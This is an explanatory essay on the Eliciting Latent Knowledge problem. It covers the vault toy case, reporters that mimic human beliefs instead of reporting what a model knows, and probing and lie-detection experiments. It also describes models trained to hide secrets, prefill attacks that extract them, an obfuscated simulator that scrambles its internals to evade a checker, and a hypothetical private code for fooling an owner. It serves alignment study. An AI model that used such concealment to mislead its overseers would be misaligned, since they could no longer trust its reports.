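# Eliciting Latent Knowledge: Criticisms of Paul Christiano's Problem and Its Status in 2026

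## What is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, and what would count as solving it?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend. The problem is how to train a system to report what it knows, even where people could not tell a true report from a convincing false one. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) posed it in *Eliciting latent knowledge* for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded. They asked for a training method that works whatever the system's internal workings turn out to be. Some critics think this requirement is too strict, and others doubt that the problem is clearly defined or solvable.

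"Latent" here means hidden from the people questioning the AI. The AI may know more than they do because it has better instruments, or only because it interprets the same data better. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drone that streams its camera and laser-ranging data to a human operator. The operator receives the same data as the drone's software but cannot interpret the laser points, so the software may know much more about what is in front of the drone.

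### The vault and the camera

Christiano and colleagues work mostly with one toy case. An AI controls the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. The machinery is too complicated for the owner to operate, so the AI chooses the actions. It relies on a predictor, a learned model that predicts future camera footage from the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions. People rate samples of predicted footage, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and a search procedure looks for actions whose predicted footage the second model rates highly.

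The system is both useful and dangerous because nobody has to understand the actions it chooses. Some sequence of actions might replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. The predicted footage would look as good as footage of a safe diamond, so the search would not rule those actions out. But the predictor must have registered the tampering somewhere, or it could not have predicted what the camera would show once it stopped showing the room. If the owner could ask the predictor whether the diamond is still there and get the answer "no", she could reject the plan without understanding how the theft worked.

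For this she needs a reporter, a model that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language. Training a reporter requires questions with known answers, which people can supply for easy scenes. For instance, a weak AI might operate the vault, so that any tampering is clumsy enough for everyone to see. The hope is that a reporter that answers correctly in easy scenes will still answer honestly when a stronger AI does something people cannot follow. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight, because the predictor has already worked out what is happening in the scene and the reporter only has to put it into words.

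### Two reporters, one set of answers

To see how the hope could fail, they suppose that the predictor and the person each model the world with a Bayes net, a network in which the probabilities for each variable depend on the variables that feed into it. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the person's might have a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country".

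One possible reporter, the direct translator, finds the diamond among the predictor's points in space, converts its position into the person's categories and answers accordingly. Another, the human simulator, ignores almost everything in the predictor's state except the footage and the actions. It works out what a person who saw them would conclude and gives that as its answer.

On the easy scenes, a person would correctly conclude what happened, so the two reporters give the same answer to every training question. Training uses gradient descent, which adjusts a model's parameters step by step to reduce its errors, and neither reporter makes any errors on these questions. Their answers differ only when a theft leaves no visible trace. The translator then answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is safe. With a simulator in place, the search still favours plans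 that fool people, as it did without a reporter.

The argument doesn't establish whether gradient descent would find the simulator or the translator, only that correct answers to easy questions give no assurance either way. Wrong answers in the training data make the problem worse, because the simulator copies people's mistakes while the translator is penalized for contradicting them. Christiano and colleagues assume error-free labels because they consider the problem hard enough without this complication.

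The same ambiguity arises outside the vault example. Friedl and colleagues imagine a model that learns to judge whether code is correct from an engineer's labels, all of which are accurate. The model could learn to predict whether the code is correct or what the engineer would conclude, and these predictions would differ only on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to catch. They call the second policy an evaluation simulator, because the judge need not be human. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) still describes the problem using the original terms, translator and simulator.

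More cameras might not help. Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* raises the concern that a better simulator would predict the readings of all the sensors, including those the developers had held back, and then answer as a person who saw all of them would.

Better labels have a similar problem. Someone could operate the vault, tamper with it on purpose and then label the result, since an operator knows things that an observer would miss. Christiano and colleagues suppose that a person could think of a hundred software flaws in the camera and that the operator exploits the ninth. A simulator of a casual observer would get this case wrong, but one that checks all hundred flaws would get it right and still miss an attack that relied on physics no human understands. AI assistants could help people understand more, but a gap remains if gradient descent acquires some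 knowledge more easily than any assistant can explain it.

So Christiano and colleagues turn to the reporter's structure and consider penalising complexity. This could favour a translator over a simulator, because translating between the predictor's model and the human's seems simpler than modelling all of human reasoning. But the translator's complexity depends on the predictor. If the predictor represents the world in a vast and alien way, the translator may have to be very complex, while the simulator stays the same size because the human reasoning it models hasn't changed.

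Some invented numbers show the effect. Suppose people have answered 1,000 training questions correctly, and both reporters match all 1,000. Suppose also that the predictor is so large that the translator costs 900 units of complexity and the simulator 400. If training minimises the number of errors plus 0.01 times the complexity, then:

| Reporter | Errors | Complexity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
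| Direct translator | 0 | 900 | 0 + 9 = 9 |
| Human simulator | 0 | 400 | 0 + 4 = 4 |

Training selects the simulator, and would do so with any positive weight on complexity. With a simpler predictor, the translator's complexity might be only 150 units, and the same rule would select the translator, with a score of 1.5 against the simulator's 4. The developers could also try to get the translator selected by adding questions that it gets right and the simulator gets wrong. Six such questions would outweigh the five-point gap in the table. But they would have to be questions that people get wrong, and people write the answer key, so the key would contain the same mistakes.

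### The worst-case standard

Under ARC's rules, a training strategy fails as soon as anyone can describe a plausible way for training to turn out in which the reporter gives bad answers, however unlikely that outcome is. A developer therefore can't save the proposal by replying that real predictors will probably not be like this. Christiano and colleagues adopt the rule because they fear that methods which work on human-level AI could break down soon afterwards, with little warning and little time to find new ones. They also expect it to speed up research, because testing an idea against a simple imagined case takes far less time than running an experiment. Whether these reasons justify the rule is a separate dispute.

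In practice the standard takes the form of a game between a builder and a breaker, roles that one researcher can play alone.

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker describes a test case, meaning a concrete way that the predictor and the person might each work.
3. The builder says which reporter the strategy should produce in that case.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that it could produce instead.
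5. The builder may attack the scenario, either by pressing for details until it contradicts itself or by arguing that training would find the good reporter after all.

If the scenario holds up, the builder needs a new strategy; otherwise, the breaker needs a new scenario. The game can end with a strategy that nobody can break on paper, which would then be ready for experiments. It can also end with a test case that defeats every strategy anyone can think of, which would undermine the intuition that ELK ought to be possible.

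Another proposal in the same paper shows how inventive the breaker is allowed to be. The builder penalises reporters that draw on late stages of the predictor's computation. This is meant to favour the translator, which can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that a theft occurs, over the simulator, which needs the finished footage in case a clue appears late. The breaker responds with a robber who first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond forever, and who steals the diamond only if nobody will notice. Once the camera is rigged, what people will believe is clear before it is clear whether the theft will happen, so the penalty favours a reporter that reports the belief.

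The word "plausible" still rules out some scenarios. They may be very strange, but they may not contradict themselves or the known facts. Christiano had described the routine earlier, for alignment in general, in *My research methodology*. One of his failure stories there involves an AI that simulates the world atom by atom. He noticed that the story was inconsistent, because the simulation would have to include the computer running it. However, a version with a less literal simulation raised the same alignment difficulty.

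A solution must also be competitive, meaning that the modified system has to train with a similar amount of computation, run about as fast and do its original job about as well as the system it replaces. Without this condition, one could propose having people study the predictor until they understand it. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

### Which questions count

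A solution must work even if training turns out badly, but the reporter only has to answer "straightforward" questions, which Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* defines as those with an unambiguous right answer that the model knows. The breaker therefore has to show that the model understands the question, that its answer is plainly wrong, and that it has the knowledge to do better.

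A solution has to handle a thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake, but not one who replaces its carbon atoms one at a time over many years, because then it is unclear what "the same diamond" means. The reporter also doesn't have to teach people new concepts. If events beyond human understanding are under way and people have no means of asking about them, the reporter doesn't have to mention them. Christiano and colleagues think solving this narrow version may be enough for safety, because an AI that keeps people alive and well, and answers truthfully about whether it is doing so, would leave them time to settle the harder questions later.

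The weak point in this definition is the word "knows", which Christiano and colleagues have not defined formally and do not expect to before the problem is solved. They offer three informal signs that a model knows a fact. The fact should have observable effects, some feature of the model's computation should track it reliably, and that tracking should be part of the reason the model predicts well. A predictor that predicts the footage correctly because it has represented the camera tampering meets all three. They leave the remaining cases to human judgement and argue that this does little harm for now, because the proposals to date fail in cases where nobody would dispute what the model knew.

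### The 2022 prize

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened the builder's side of the game to the public. It received 197 proposals, according to its *ELK prize results*. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000.

None of this money went to a solution. To win a prize, a proposal had to handle every counterexample ARC had listed so far, so that the breaker would need to add something new to the scenario to defeat it. Those counterexamples allowed the predictor's model of the world to be arbitrarily larger than the human one, and they allowed tampering that no later action could expose. ARC published the new counterexamples alongside the winning ideas. It had offered up to $50,000 for a proposal that was new to ARC and either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break, but no award exceeded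 $20,000. Most submissions explored approaches that ARC had also considered.

Honourable mentions went to ideas that a known objection defeated. Several entrants, for example, wanted to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, because a simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage is the same. But a simulator can use that internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among the stories that fit the footage, so its answers vary enough to earn the reward without becoming more honest.

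Sam Marks's proposal lasted longer and won $20,000, the largest award listed in Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. In its starting example, a robber hides the theft by putting up a screen in front of the camera that shows a film of the room with the diamond in place. The screen takes one second to go up on the first attempt, half a second on the second, a quarter on the third, and so on. If on the tenth attempt it goes up entirely between two frames, the footage shows nothing odd. Almost nothing else in the world has changed since the ninth attempt, and the direct translator reports a theft both times. The human simulator reports a theft on the first nine attempts, then reports on the tenth that the diamond is safe.

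It seems that a training process could detect that jump. Marks proposed requiring the reporter to be continuous, so that small changes in the world produce small changes in its answers. This requires a measure of how much the world has changed, and the obvious candidate is the predictor's internal state. Developers would pick pairs of inputs that give the predictor similar activations (the numbers inside the network as it runs) and penalise the reporter whenever its two answers are very different.

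The breaker replies that nearby activations need not represent similar worlds. A predictor might store the scene as a list of sentences in some internal language, where inserting the word "not" is a tiny edit that reverses the meaning. The direct translator, which is the honest reporter, has to follow the meaning, so its answers change abruptly and it incurs the penalty, while a human simulator's answers can easily change more smoothly.

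The builder can try to repair the proposal by training the predictor to use a more continuous representation, such as one where the scene evolves smoothly over time. The Alignment Research Center doubted that such a representation exists in general, and pointed out that the physical world is not always smooth either, since a slight change in a ball's momentum can abruptly change where the ball is a few seconds later. The center had not seen or found a definition of continuity that avoids these problems, or even one under which the translator is reliably more continuous than the simulator.

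## Is the worst case the right standard?

ARC defends the worst-case standard mainly because it lets researchers work through ideas quickly, ruling out most of them on paper. ARC acknowledges that it may overlook a method that would work because of how real networks happen to be organised.

Some critics think the worst-case standard is too strict because it rules out methods that would probably work. Others think it isn't strict enough, because a method could work in every case anyone can describe and still fail.

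### Toy cases and real networks

A reader of the original ELK report asked whether its Bayes nets were a realistic test. Gradient descent adjusts continuous numbers, but the structure of a Bayes net depends on discrete choices about which variables to connect, so it wasn't clear that gradient descent could learn one. ARC replied that the net was a guess at what an opaque neural network might be doing inside, so nobody had to train one. ARC didn't think the guess was particularly realistic either, but expected that if ELK failed in a case this simple, it would probably fail in messier real cases.

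That inference is reasonable for a method that doesn't depend on the kind of network, but weaker for one that relies on something real networks have and the toy case lacks. A language model, for example, learns from a lot of human writing, so it probably represents many of the concepts people use, and a direct translator for it might be fairly simple. The vault's predictor learns from camera footage and is less likely to represent the world as people do. A method built for language models could therefore be useful even if it fails in the vault.

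The same reader suggested training many different reporters and investigating whenever any of them reported that the diamond was gone. ARC broadly agreed, but noted that this only works if training hasn't pushed some reporters to give alarming answers or simply to differ from the others. Under the worst-case rule, that possibility is enough to reject the proposal, while an engineer would want to know how often it happens.

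A participant in the 2022 contest later turned this into a general complaint. If the aim is to make a catastrophe as unlikely as possible, ranking proposals by how much they help seems natural. But a method that yields an honest reporter in 90% of the ways training might plausibly go would fail the worst-case standard, just as one that does so in 40% would. The participant also wondered what ARC would do if it expected human-level AI within two years and still had no worst-case solution.

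Ranking methods requires an estimate of how often each one succeeds. A success rate measured on today's models is a good guide to later models only if they are similar in the relevant ways, and Christiano and colleagues adopted their worst-case rule because they feared that a method could break down with little warning. Still, experiments can at least show whether the bad cases occur in existing networks.

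### Models that know better than they answer

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues set up a test in which they knew what the model knew. They fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a particular kind of mistake when it contained the name Bob. In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high. Using eight base models and twelve sets of questions, they made 96 "quirky" models.

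They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a network's activations and score how likely a statement is to be true. A probe is in effect a very small reporter. In the hardest test, the probe learned only from the easiest quarter of the questions in Alice's contexts and had to judge the hardest quarter in Bob's. The training data was ambiguous in much the same way as in the vault example. In Alice's contexts, the correct answer is also the answer the model gives, so a probe could learn to track either.

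The measure was AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1. On the hard questions, a probe that had learned Bob's answers scored 0.53, and one that had learned the correct answers in Alice's contexts scored 0.87. The best method in the hardest test scored 0.79, which recovers about three quarters of the gap:

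(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) ≈ 0.76

The exact figure was 75%, compared with 89% without the jump from easy to hard questions. A probe trained on the correct answers in Bob's contexts recovered 98% of the gap, so nearly all of the knowledge was present there. Most of the shortfall therefore came from having to extrapolate.

The results depended heavily on which layer of the network the probe read. Probes on middle layers usually tracked the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes tracked what the model was about to answer. So Mallen and colleagues used the earliest layer that was nearly as informative as the best one. ARC's breaker had already defeated a similar rule, which penalised reporters that use late stages of the computation, with the example of a robber who rigs the camera first. No comparable problem spoiled the rule in these language models. This pattern across layers is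 the kind of structure that ARC admits it may miss, and it counts in favour of the critics who find the standard too strict.

Mallen and colleagues also tried mechanistic anomaly detection, which flags answers that the model seems to have produced in an unusual way but does not try to correct them. They fitted the detector only on Alice's easy questions, and it distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. It did less well on three tasks where fine-tuning had barely changed the model's answers. Bob's name appeared in those prompts too, so the detector was probably responding to more than the name.

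Other results were less encouraging. Two of the probing methods need no labels, because they look for a direction in the activations along which a statement and its negation get opposite scores. In principle this suits ELK well, since the methods can learn from questions that people cannot answer. But when Mallen and colleagues trained them on all the questions, including the hard ones, performance fell from 54% of the gap to 15% for one method and 36% for the other. For one model, Mistral 7B, switching from a single phrasing to a mixture of ten or more also cut the average across methods from 63% to 41%, although the best method's score barely fell.

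A probe with these flaws could still be worth having. Mallen and colleagues point out that a new source of answers can help even if it is no more accurate than existing ones, provided it makes different mistakes. This standard is much lower than ARC's. Someone who checks an AI's code with a probe, a human reviewer and a second model needs at least one of them to catch each bug, which is easier than building a reporter that never fails.

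### Secrets and unspoken thoughts

Later experiments used models trained to conceal information. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without stating it, as in the party game Taboo. The word never appeared in the model's training data or prompt. Both ordinary questioning strategies and tools that read the model's activations recovered the word.

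A follow-up, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), tested techniques on three families of models that acted on a secret but denied knowing it. One gave replies that fitted a female user, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers judged each technique by whether it helped another language model, acting as auditor, to guess the secret. Many techniques beat simple baselines, but the best in every setting was a prefill attack, which doesn't involve looking inside the model. The auditor writes the opening words of the model's reply and lets the model finish.

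This helps anyone who has to audit such a model now, but it is weak evidence about ELK. A prefill works when the model would readily state what it knows and has only learned not to when asked directly. In the vault example, nothing in the system may ever have learned to put the relevant knowledge into words. Given the opening "The diamond is", a human simulator could complete the sentence with what a person would believe.

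By 2026 researchers had tools that could describe a model's internal activity in words without being trained on correct descriptions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool, made by training two copies of a language model together. The first turns an activation into a short text, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from the text alone. The pair is rewarded for accurate reconstruction, so the text has to carry information about the activation. Anthropic used the tool when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers checked such findings with independent methods.

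Because nobody labels the explanations, this training avoids the problem of human mistakes in the labels. However, it doesn't explicitly reward explanations for being faithful, or even readable. A breaker could describe a pair of models that develops a private code. The text might read "the diamond is safe", while an odd choice of words tells the second model that the camera has been tampered with. Reconstruction would be excellent, but the owner would still be fooled. The training objective alone would not rule this out. Nothing suggests that the actual tool does this, though, and both models start out as ordinary language models, which probably makes it less likely.

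In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, Feng (2026) tries to make the output easier to check. The system takes a direction in a model's activations and writes example texts that should activate it strongly. Anyone can then run those texts through the original model to check that they do. The system found activating texts for 89% of a held-out set of features, which are directions that another interpretability tool had picked out. It also identified the concepts behind artificially added directions about as well as the natural language autoencoders did.

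The check confirms that a text activates the direction, but a person still has to work out what the texts have in common. This would be hard in the case that ELK is about. Suppose one direction tracks whether the diamond is safe and another tracks whether a person would think it is. Any scene that people understand correctly activates both directions or neither. The directions differ only on scenes that fool people, and a person looking at such a scene wouldn't realise they were being fooled.

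The leading laboratories have put more weight on methods they can test soon. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering of networks in favour of problems where experiments can measure progress (Smith and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, December 2025). Anthropic's team made a similar move a year later and now favours work likely to help with safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). Part of the reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, so their written reasoning may become a poorer guide to what they are doing. Lindsey's example is Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Lindsey argues that this concern makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring methods that inspect a model's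 activations directly.

### Why planted knowledge is an easy case

Researchers plant knowledge because they need to know the right answer to score a method, but this also makes the problem easier. Mallen and colleagues started with models that had learned facts from human text, then made small changes that produced errors in some contexts. The correct answer was available in human terms before the experiment began, and a linear probe could recover most of it. A worst-case predictor, by contrast, might have no compact representation of anything a person would ask about.

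The errors were also simple. Bob follows a rule such as checking whether a sentence contains a negation word. A human simulator's errors would be much subtler and would appear only on questions that people can't check. The "hard" questions in these experiments were hard only relative to the rest of the set. The researchers had the answers, so they could find out that middle layers work better than late ones. With questions nobody can answer, they would have to assume that middle layers still work better.

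One sceptic of ELK research, who thought much of it had reinvented existing interpretability methods, suggested testing ELK on models that may contain new knowledge, for instance by extracting scientific knowledge from a system like the protein-structure model AlphaFold. Laboratory work could later confirm or refute the reporter's answers. Researchers would not have to plant the knowledge and could still score the answers, though only for facts that people can eventually check.

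So the experiments make it more likely that ordinary methods work on models like today's. They are much weaker evidence that those methods would work on a model whose concepts have diverged from human ones, which is the case ARC wants to cover.

### Failures nobody can describe

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in July 2022 that ELK research doesn't engage with the hardest part of alignment. He expects a "sharp left turn", when an AI's abilities suddenly generalise far beyond its training but its alignment does not. He criticised a plan to train a reporter alongside an AI as it became more capable, and to use what the reporter revealed to train away bad behaviour. He attributed the plan to an imaginary version of the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, and warned that he might be misrepresenting the real one.

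He first argues that the dangerous abilities might not come from gradient descent. Modern humans get most of their abilities from accumulated cultural knowledge and very few from recent genetic changes. If an AI likewise gains abilities by thinking and learning from its surroundings, developers may not be able to correct them quickly by adjusting its parameters, even if a reporter reveals the problem.

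His second argument is that the AI's concepts might suddenly become unreadable. He imagines someone scanning animal brains throughout evolution. They get good at decoding vision in early mammals, and their tools still work on primates. Then one species invents language and abstract mathematics, and tools built for the visual cortex are little use for reading thoughts about topology. A reporter might fail in the same way, just when the AI became dangerous. A reporter that kept up would need to be very capable itself, and developers would then have to keep it honest through its own left turn.

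Christiano replied that he already looks for such cases and doesn't find them decisive. He listed several ways an AI might gain abilities outside gradient descent: an internal search for good strategies, natural selection among patterns of thought inside it, reasoning about how to think better, and the design of new algorithms. He argued that an internal search raises much the same problem as the outer training process, except that training must also make the inner search aligned. He also argued that an AI that improves its own thinking will try to stay aligned if it is aligned to begin with. He accepted that some of these are real problems but saw none that ruled out ARC's approach.

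He replied to the second argument that ARC pictures a reporter that is updated with the model, rather than a separate AI decoding an alien mind after the fact. Given a good reporter before a step of gradient descent, the task is to find a good one after that step. He asked Soares to describe a computation that would keep the AI's own thinking accurate in new situations while the reporter's answers became inaccurate. Without that description, he thought, the argument amounted to a claim that ELK might be unsolvable.

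Another commenter objected that Christiano was assuming away the hard part, which may be finding a concrete description of the problem. A method that works only on failures people can describe will tend to produce strategies that ignore unknown unknowns. In computer security, by contrast, a careful designer worries about attacks nobody has thought of yet.

Christiano answered that "concrete" doesn't mean "formal" or limited to thinking that humans understand. One can suppose, for example, that the AI relies on a fact about physics that people don't know. He would take a vague warning more seriously if many promising approaches had failed for some shared reason that was hard to pin down. But existing approaches fail for reasons people can state plainly, so he saw no such pattern to support the warning about a sharp left turn.

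Christiano's position is stronger than the objection as advice on how to do research, because a researcher can't fix a flaw that nobody can identify. The objection is stronger when the standard is treated as a guarantee. "Worst case" here means the worst case that someone has managed to describe, so a proposal could pass for years because its critics hadn't thought of the case that breaks it. This matters little in practice for now, since no proposal has passed.

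One failure that people can describe is a problem for ELK's set-up. In a discussion in December 2022, Christiano agreed in principle that a network with an external workspace, even something like pencil and paper, can think in ways that differ in kind from what happens inside the network. Such a system might set out to disempower humanity without representing that fact anywhere in its activations. A reporter that read only the network's internal state would then miss it. The reporter would also have to read the notes and understand how the whole system used them.

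### Insurance

In 2026 Christiano returned to ARC as executive director and made a more modest case for this kind of work. He guesses there is a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, meaning that developers could no longer use them to get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. For example, models might learn to do whatever training rewards and become able to seize control in ways people can't prevent. Developers might also be unable to tell whether their AI assistants were reporting real threats or raising false alarms.

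If that happens, he expects that efforts to slow things down would gain months or years rather than decades, and that immediate emergencies would take up most of people's attention. AI systems might help with research but produce conceptual work that only looks good. So he wants people to think about fundamentally different methods now, and he regards ARC's method as the most promising backup, though he gives it about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals.

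One commenter thought the estimate made little sense, because existing methods don't align even existing models. Christiano replied that he was counting fairly crude measures as existing methods, such as adjusting models' training environments and having another model monitor them. The commenter thought the case for scaling up such adjustments was very weak, which implies a chance of breakdown well above 30%.

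Christiano's own figure also leaves a 70–80% chance that existing methods could in principle be enough. Even if they are, he thinks an AI might well take over because developers apply them badly, and he calls this one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC. He now thinks the large majority of alignment research should be about building a scientific understanding of how models behave, with a smaller effort on fundamentally new methods.

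## Is the problem well posed, and could it be impossible to solve?

ELK makes sense as a problem only if there is a fact about what a model knows, and some critics doubt that there is. Others accept that there is one but suspect that no training method can reliably get a model to report what it knows.

### Whose belief should the reporter report?

A reporter that reads the predictor's internal state might read the wrong part of it. An early critic of ELK pointed out that a network can represent a claim without believing it. To predict what happens in the vault, the predictor may have to model what the thief and a security guard think is going on. It might also model what a very capable observer with access to every sensor would conclude. That observer would nearly always agree with the predictor, so a reporter could learn to read the observer's opinion and still answer every training question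 correctly.

A human simulator has to compute a person's opinion itself. In this case, the predictor has already computed it and the reporter only looks it up, so penalising long computations would do little to discourage this.

The critic also imagined a predictor made of specialised sub-agents that disagree. A reporter might learn to consult one sub-agent that happened to be right throughout training. This could fail after training, just as a journalist who predicts a senate's votes by asking one swing voter could be wrong after the next election.

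Some beliefs may not be stored anywhere, so a reporter may have to infer them, as film viewers infer from cues how much time has passed between two scenes. The worry is that the reporter will guess from too little evidence.

One way to separate beliefs from other representations is to ask what would make them wrong. *Are language models rational?* (2024) holds that a belief is defective if it is not true. But the predictor's representation of the guard's opinion is correct as long as it matches what the guard thinks, even if the guard wrongly thinks the diamond is safe. ARC's informal signs of knowledge also separate the two, because the guard's opinion stops tracking the diamond once the thief has fooled the guard.

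The very capable observer is a harder case because its opinion might match the truth everywhere anyone has checked. That makes the right representation hard to find, but it doesn't show that there isn't one. The disagreeing sub-agents are a better reason to doubt that there is always a fact to report. If half of them represent a theft and half do not, there may be no fact about what the predictor as a whole believes.

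### Do language models have beliefs?

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for calling an internal representation belief-like:

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right about things the model should know.
- **Coherence:** it treats rephrased sentences alike and respects logic, so that a statement and its negation don't both count as true.
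- **Uniformity:** it works the same way across subjects, such as cities and arithmetic.
- **Use:** the model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, to decide what to write.

A representation can meet each condition to varying degrees. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any representation in current models meets them well enough, and think that talk of belief would be much less useful if none did. They reject the argument that a language model can't have beliefs because its training only rewards predicting text. Evolution selected only for reproduction, yet people came to track the truth about many things because doing so helped them reproduce.

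Accuracy alone is a poor guide to what a probe tracks. Herrmann and Levinstein describe probes that scored over 80% on common facts stated without negations. When the researchers added negated sentences, accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. They could fix that gap in the data, but others are harder to close. Test sentences have to be settled facts, which most Westerners also believe and which are easy to verify online. A probe that tracks what most people believe is close to a human simulator, and it could also pass the coherence test, because people's beliefs are fairly coherent.

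The fourth condition, use, looks more promising. If researchers altered the predictor's representation of the diamond, the footage it predicts from a working camera should change, whereas altering its representation of the guard's opinion should change only how it predicts the guard will behave. But this test requires some idea of what effects a belief should have, and Herrmann and Levinstein note that nobody yet has a good overall picture of how a language model arrives at its output.

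A more recent approach uses only behaviour. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested models on kidney disease screening, Werewolf (a game with hidden roles) and forecasting social science experiments. In each setting, they gave each model 16 prompts about each of 500 cases, some asking how likely something was and others asking for a decision. They inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from some of the answers and used it to predict the others.

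For highly capable models, these predictions scored between 0.8 and 0.95 on a measure that generalises AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5. Adding a second number did not detectably improve them. Weaker models were much less predictable. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) also found that larger models pass checks on the consistency of their beliefs more often.

So it is useful to describe capable models as having beliefs, at least about yes-or-no questions like these. But this doesn't settle what a reporter should report, because a human simulator could give sixteen consistent answers about the diamond, all of them wrong. Smolin and Wilder found that a model's beliefs change considerably as it reasons, so it sometimes matters which running copy of the model a question is about.

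The character a model is playing may also matter. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested this by running eight published lie-detection probes on 8,916 responses from three language models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many probes failed, especially at separating correct from incorrect answers given by the same character. These failures are examples of the problem of simulated observers in existing networks.

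In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to hide beliefs and confirmed what they believed by reading their written reasoning. Detectors that relied on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that were only prompted to lie. A judge that read the written reasoning reached 82% balanced accuracy, but partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that appeared in that reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

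### Questions with no matching concept

A model might have definite beliefs in categories that don't match human ones. Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the one the AI considers most probable given what it has observed. Their definition is precise, but it assumes that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that without this assumption, it is unclear what an honest answer would be.

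Christiano and colleagues consider people who think that flu comes from miasma, or bad air, and an AI that knows about viruses. Ten guests fall ill after a party, and someone asks whether miasma was present. Christiano and colleagues would want the AI to answer yes, because the virus produces the pattern that people attribute to miasma. If a poisoner had made the same ten guests ill, the answer should be no. They admit that the boundaries are fuzzy, and they wouldn't accept a case about miasma as a convincing counterexample to a proposal.

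Restricting ELK to straightforward questions excludes such cases but doesn't require the AI to share human categories. An AI might think in terms of constantly changing physical fields, with nothing that corresponds to "the same chair". If someone replaces a chair piece by piece within a minute, people can argue about whether it is still the same chair, but the answer "it looks the same because nothing has happened to it" would be plainly false. A questioner can often get around an unclear category by asking why things look as they do.

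This works less well when the cause is beyond human understanding. Christiano and colleagues imagine tiny machines in the brain of a man called Bob. If the machines have replaced the part of his brain that recalls the capital of France, it is plainly wrong to say that his answer comes from what he learned at school. If they only influence which random number he picks, "randomness" is an acceptable explanation, because people can't explain his pick in any more detail. Someone could therefore steer Bob through many small choices without the reporter having to mention it. Christiano and colleagues treat such subtle manipulation as a separate problem.

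The restriction is a good answer, for research purposes, to the charge that ELK is ill posed. A proposal that gives a plainly wrong answer about a stolen diamond has failed, however people define "knows" in harder cases. But part of the difficulty remains for someone relying on the reporter, because they may not be able to tell which of their questions are straightforward.

Christiano and colleagues expect this to matter little for safety, because if it has become unclear whether people are alive and well, something has already gone wrong. But the restricted problem doesn't require the reporter to flag unclear cases. The reporter could answer that everyone is fine, and a search for plans that get good answers would then favour plans that lead to unclear cases. So the restriction is safe only if every route to such a case includes an earlier step that is clearly wrong and that an honest reporter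 would have to reveal.

### What correct answers can't guarantee

Friedl and colleagues prove that a large class of training strategies can't guarantee that a model honestly reports what it knows, even assuming there is a definite fact about what it knows. These strategies reward the model for answers that an evaluator judges to be correct.

The proof builds on the ambiguity between the translator and the simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make one in some other situation, a strategy that does not distinguish between AIs that do equally well in training may produce either an honest AI or an evaluation simulator. The result is worse if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the AI can learn to predict, because every AI that performs optimally then gives the evaluator's answers, even where it believes otherwise.

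This is an impossibility theorem, but a narrower one than the paper's title, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, suggests. It shows that no strategy of this kind can guarantee an honest AI, but such a strategy might still produce one most of the time. The theorem also doesn't cover strategies that prefer one capable AI to another because of how it works inside. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods to provide feedback. The complexity penalty that Christiano and colleagues considered also falls outside the theorem.

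### A simulator in disguise

Some entrants in the 2022 contest proposed another method that examines the reporter's activations. A human simulator has to model how people think, so its activations should help a second network predict other things about people, such as how unsure they are. A direct translator's activations should help less, so training could penalise reporters whose activations make such predictions easy.

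The Alignment Research Center answered with the obfuscated human simulator. It gives the same answers as the ordinary simulator but scrambles its intermediate steps, so the second network can't use them.

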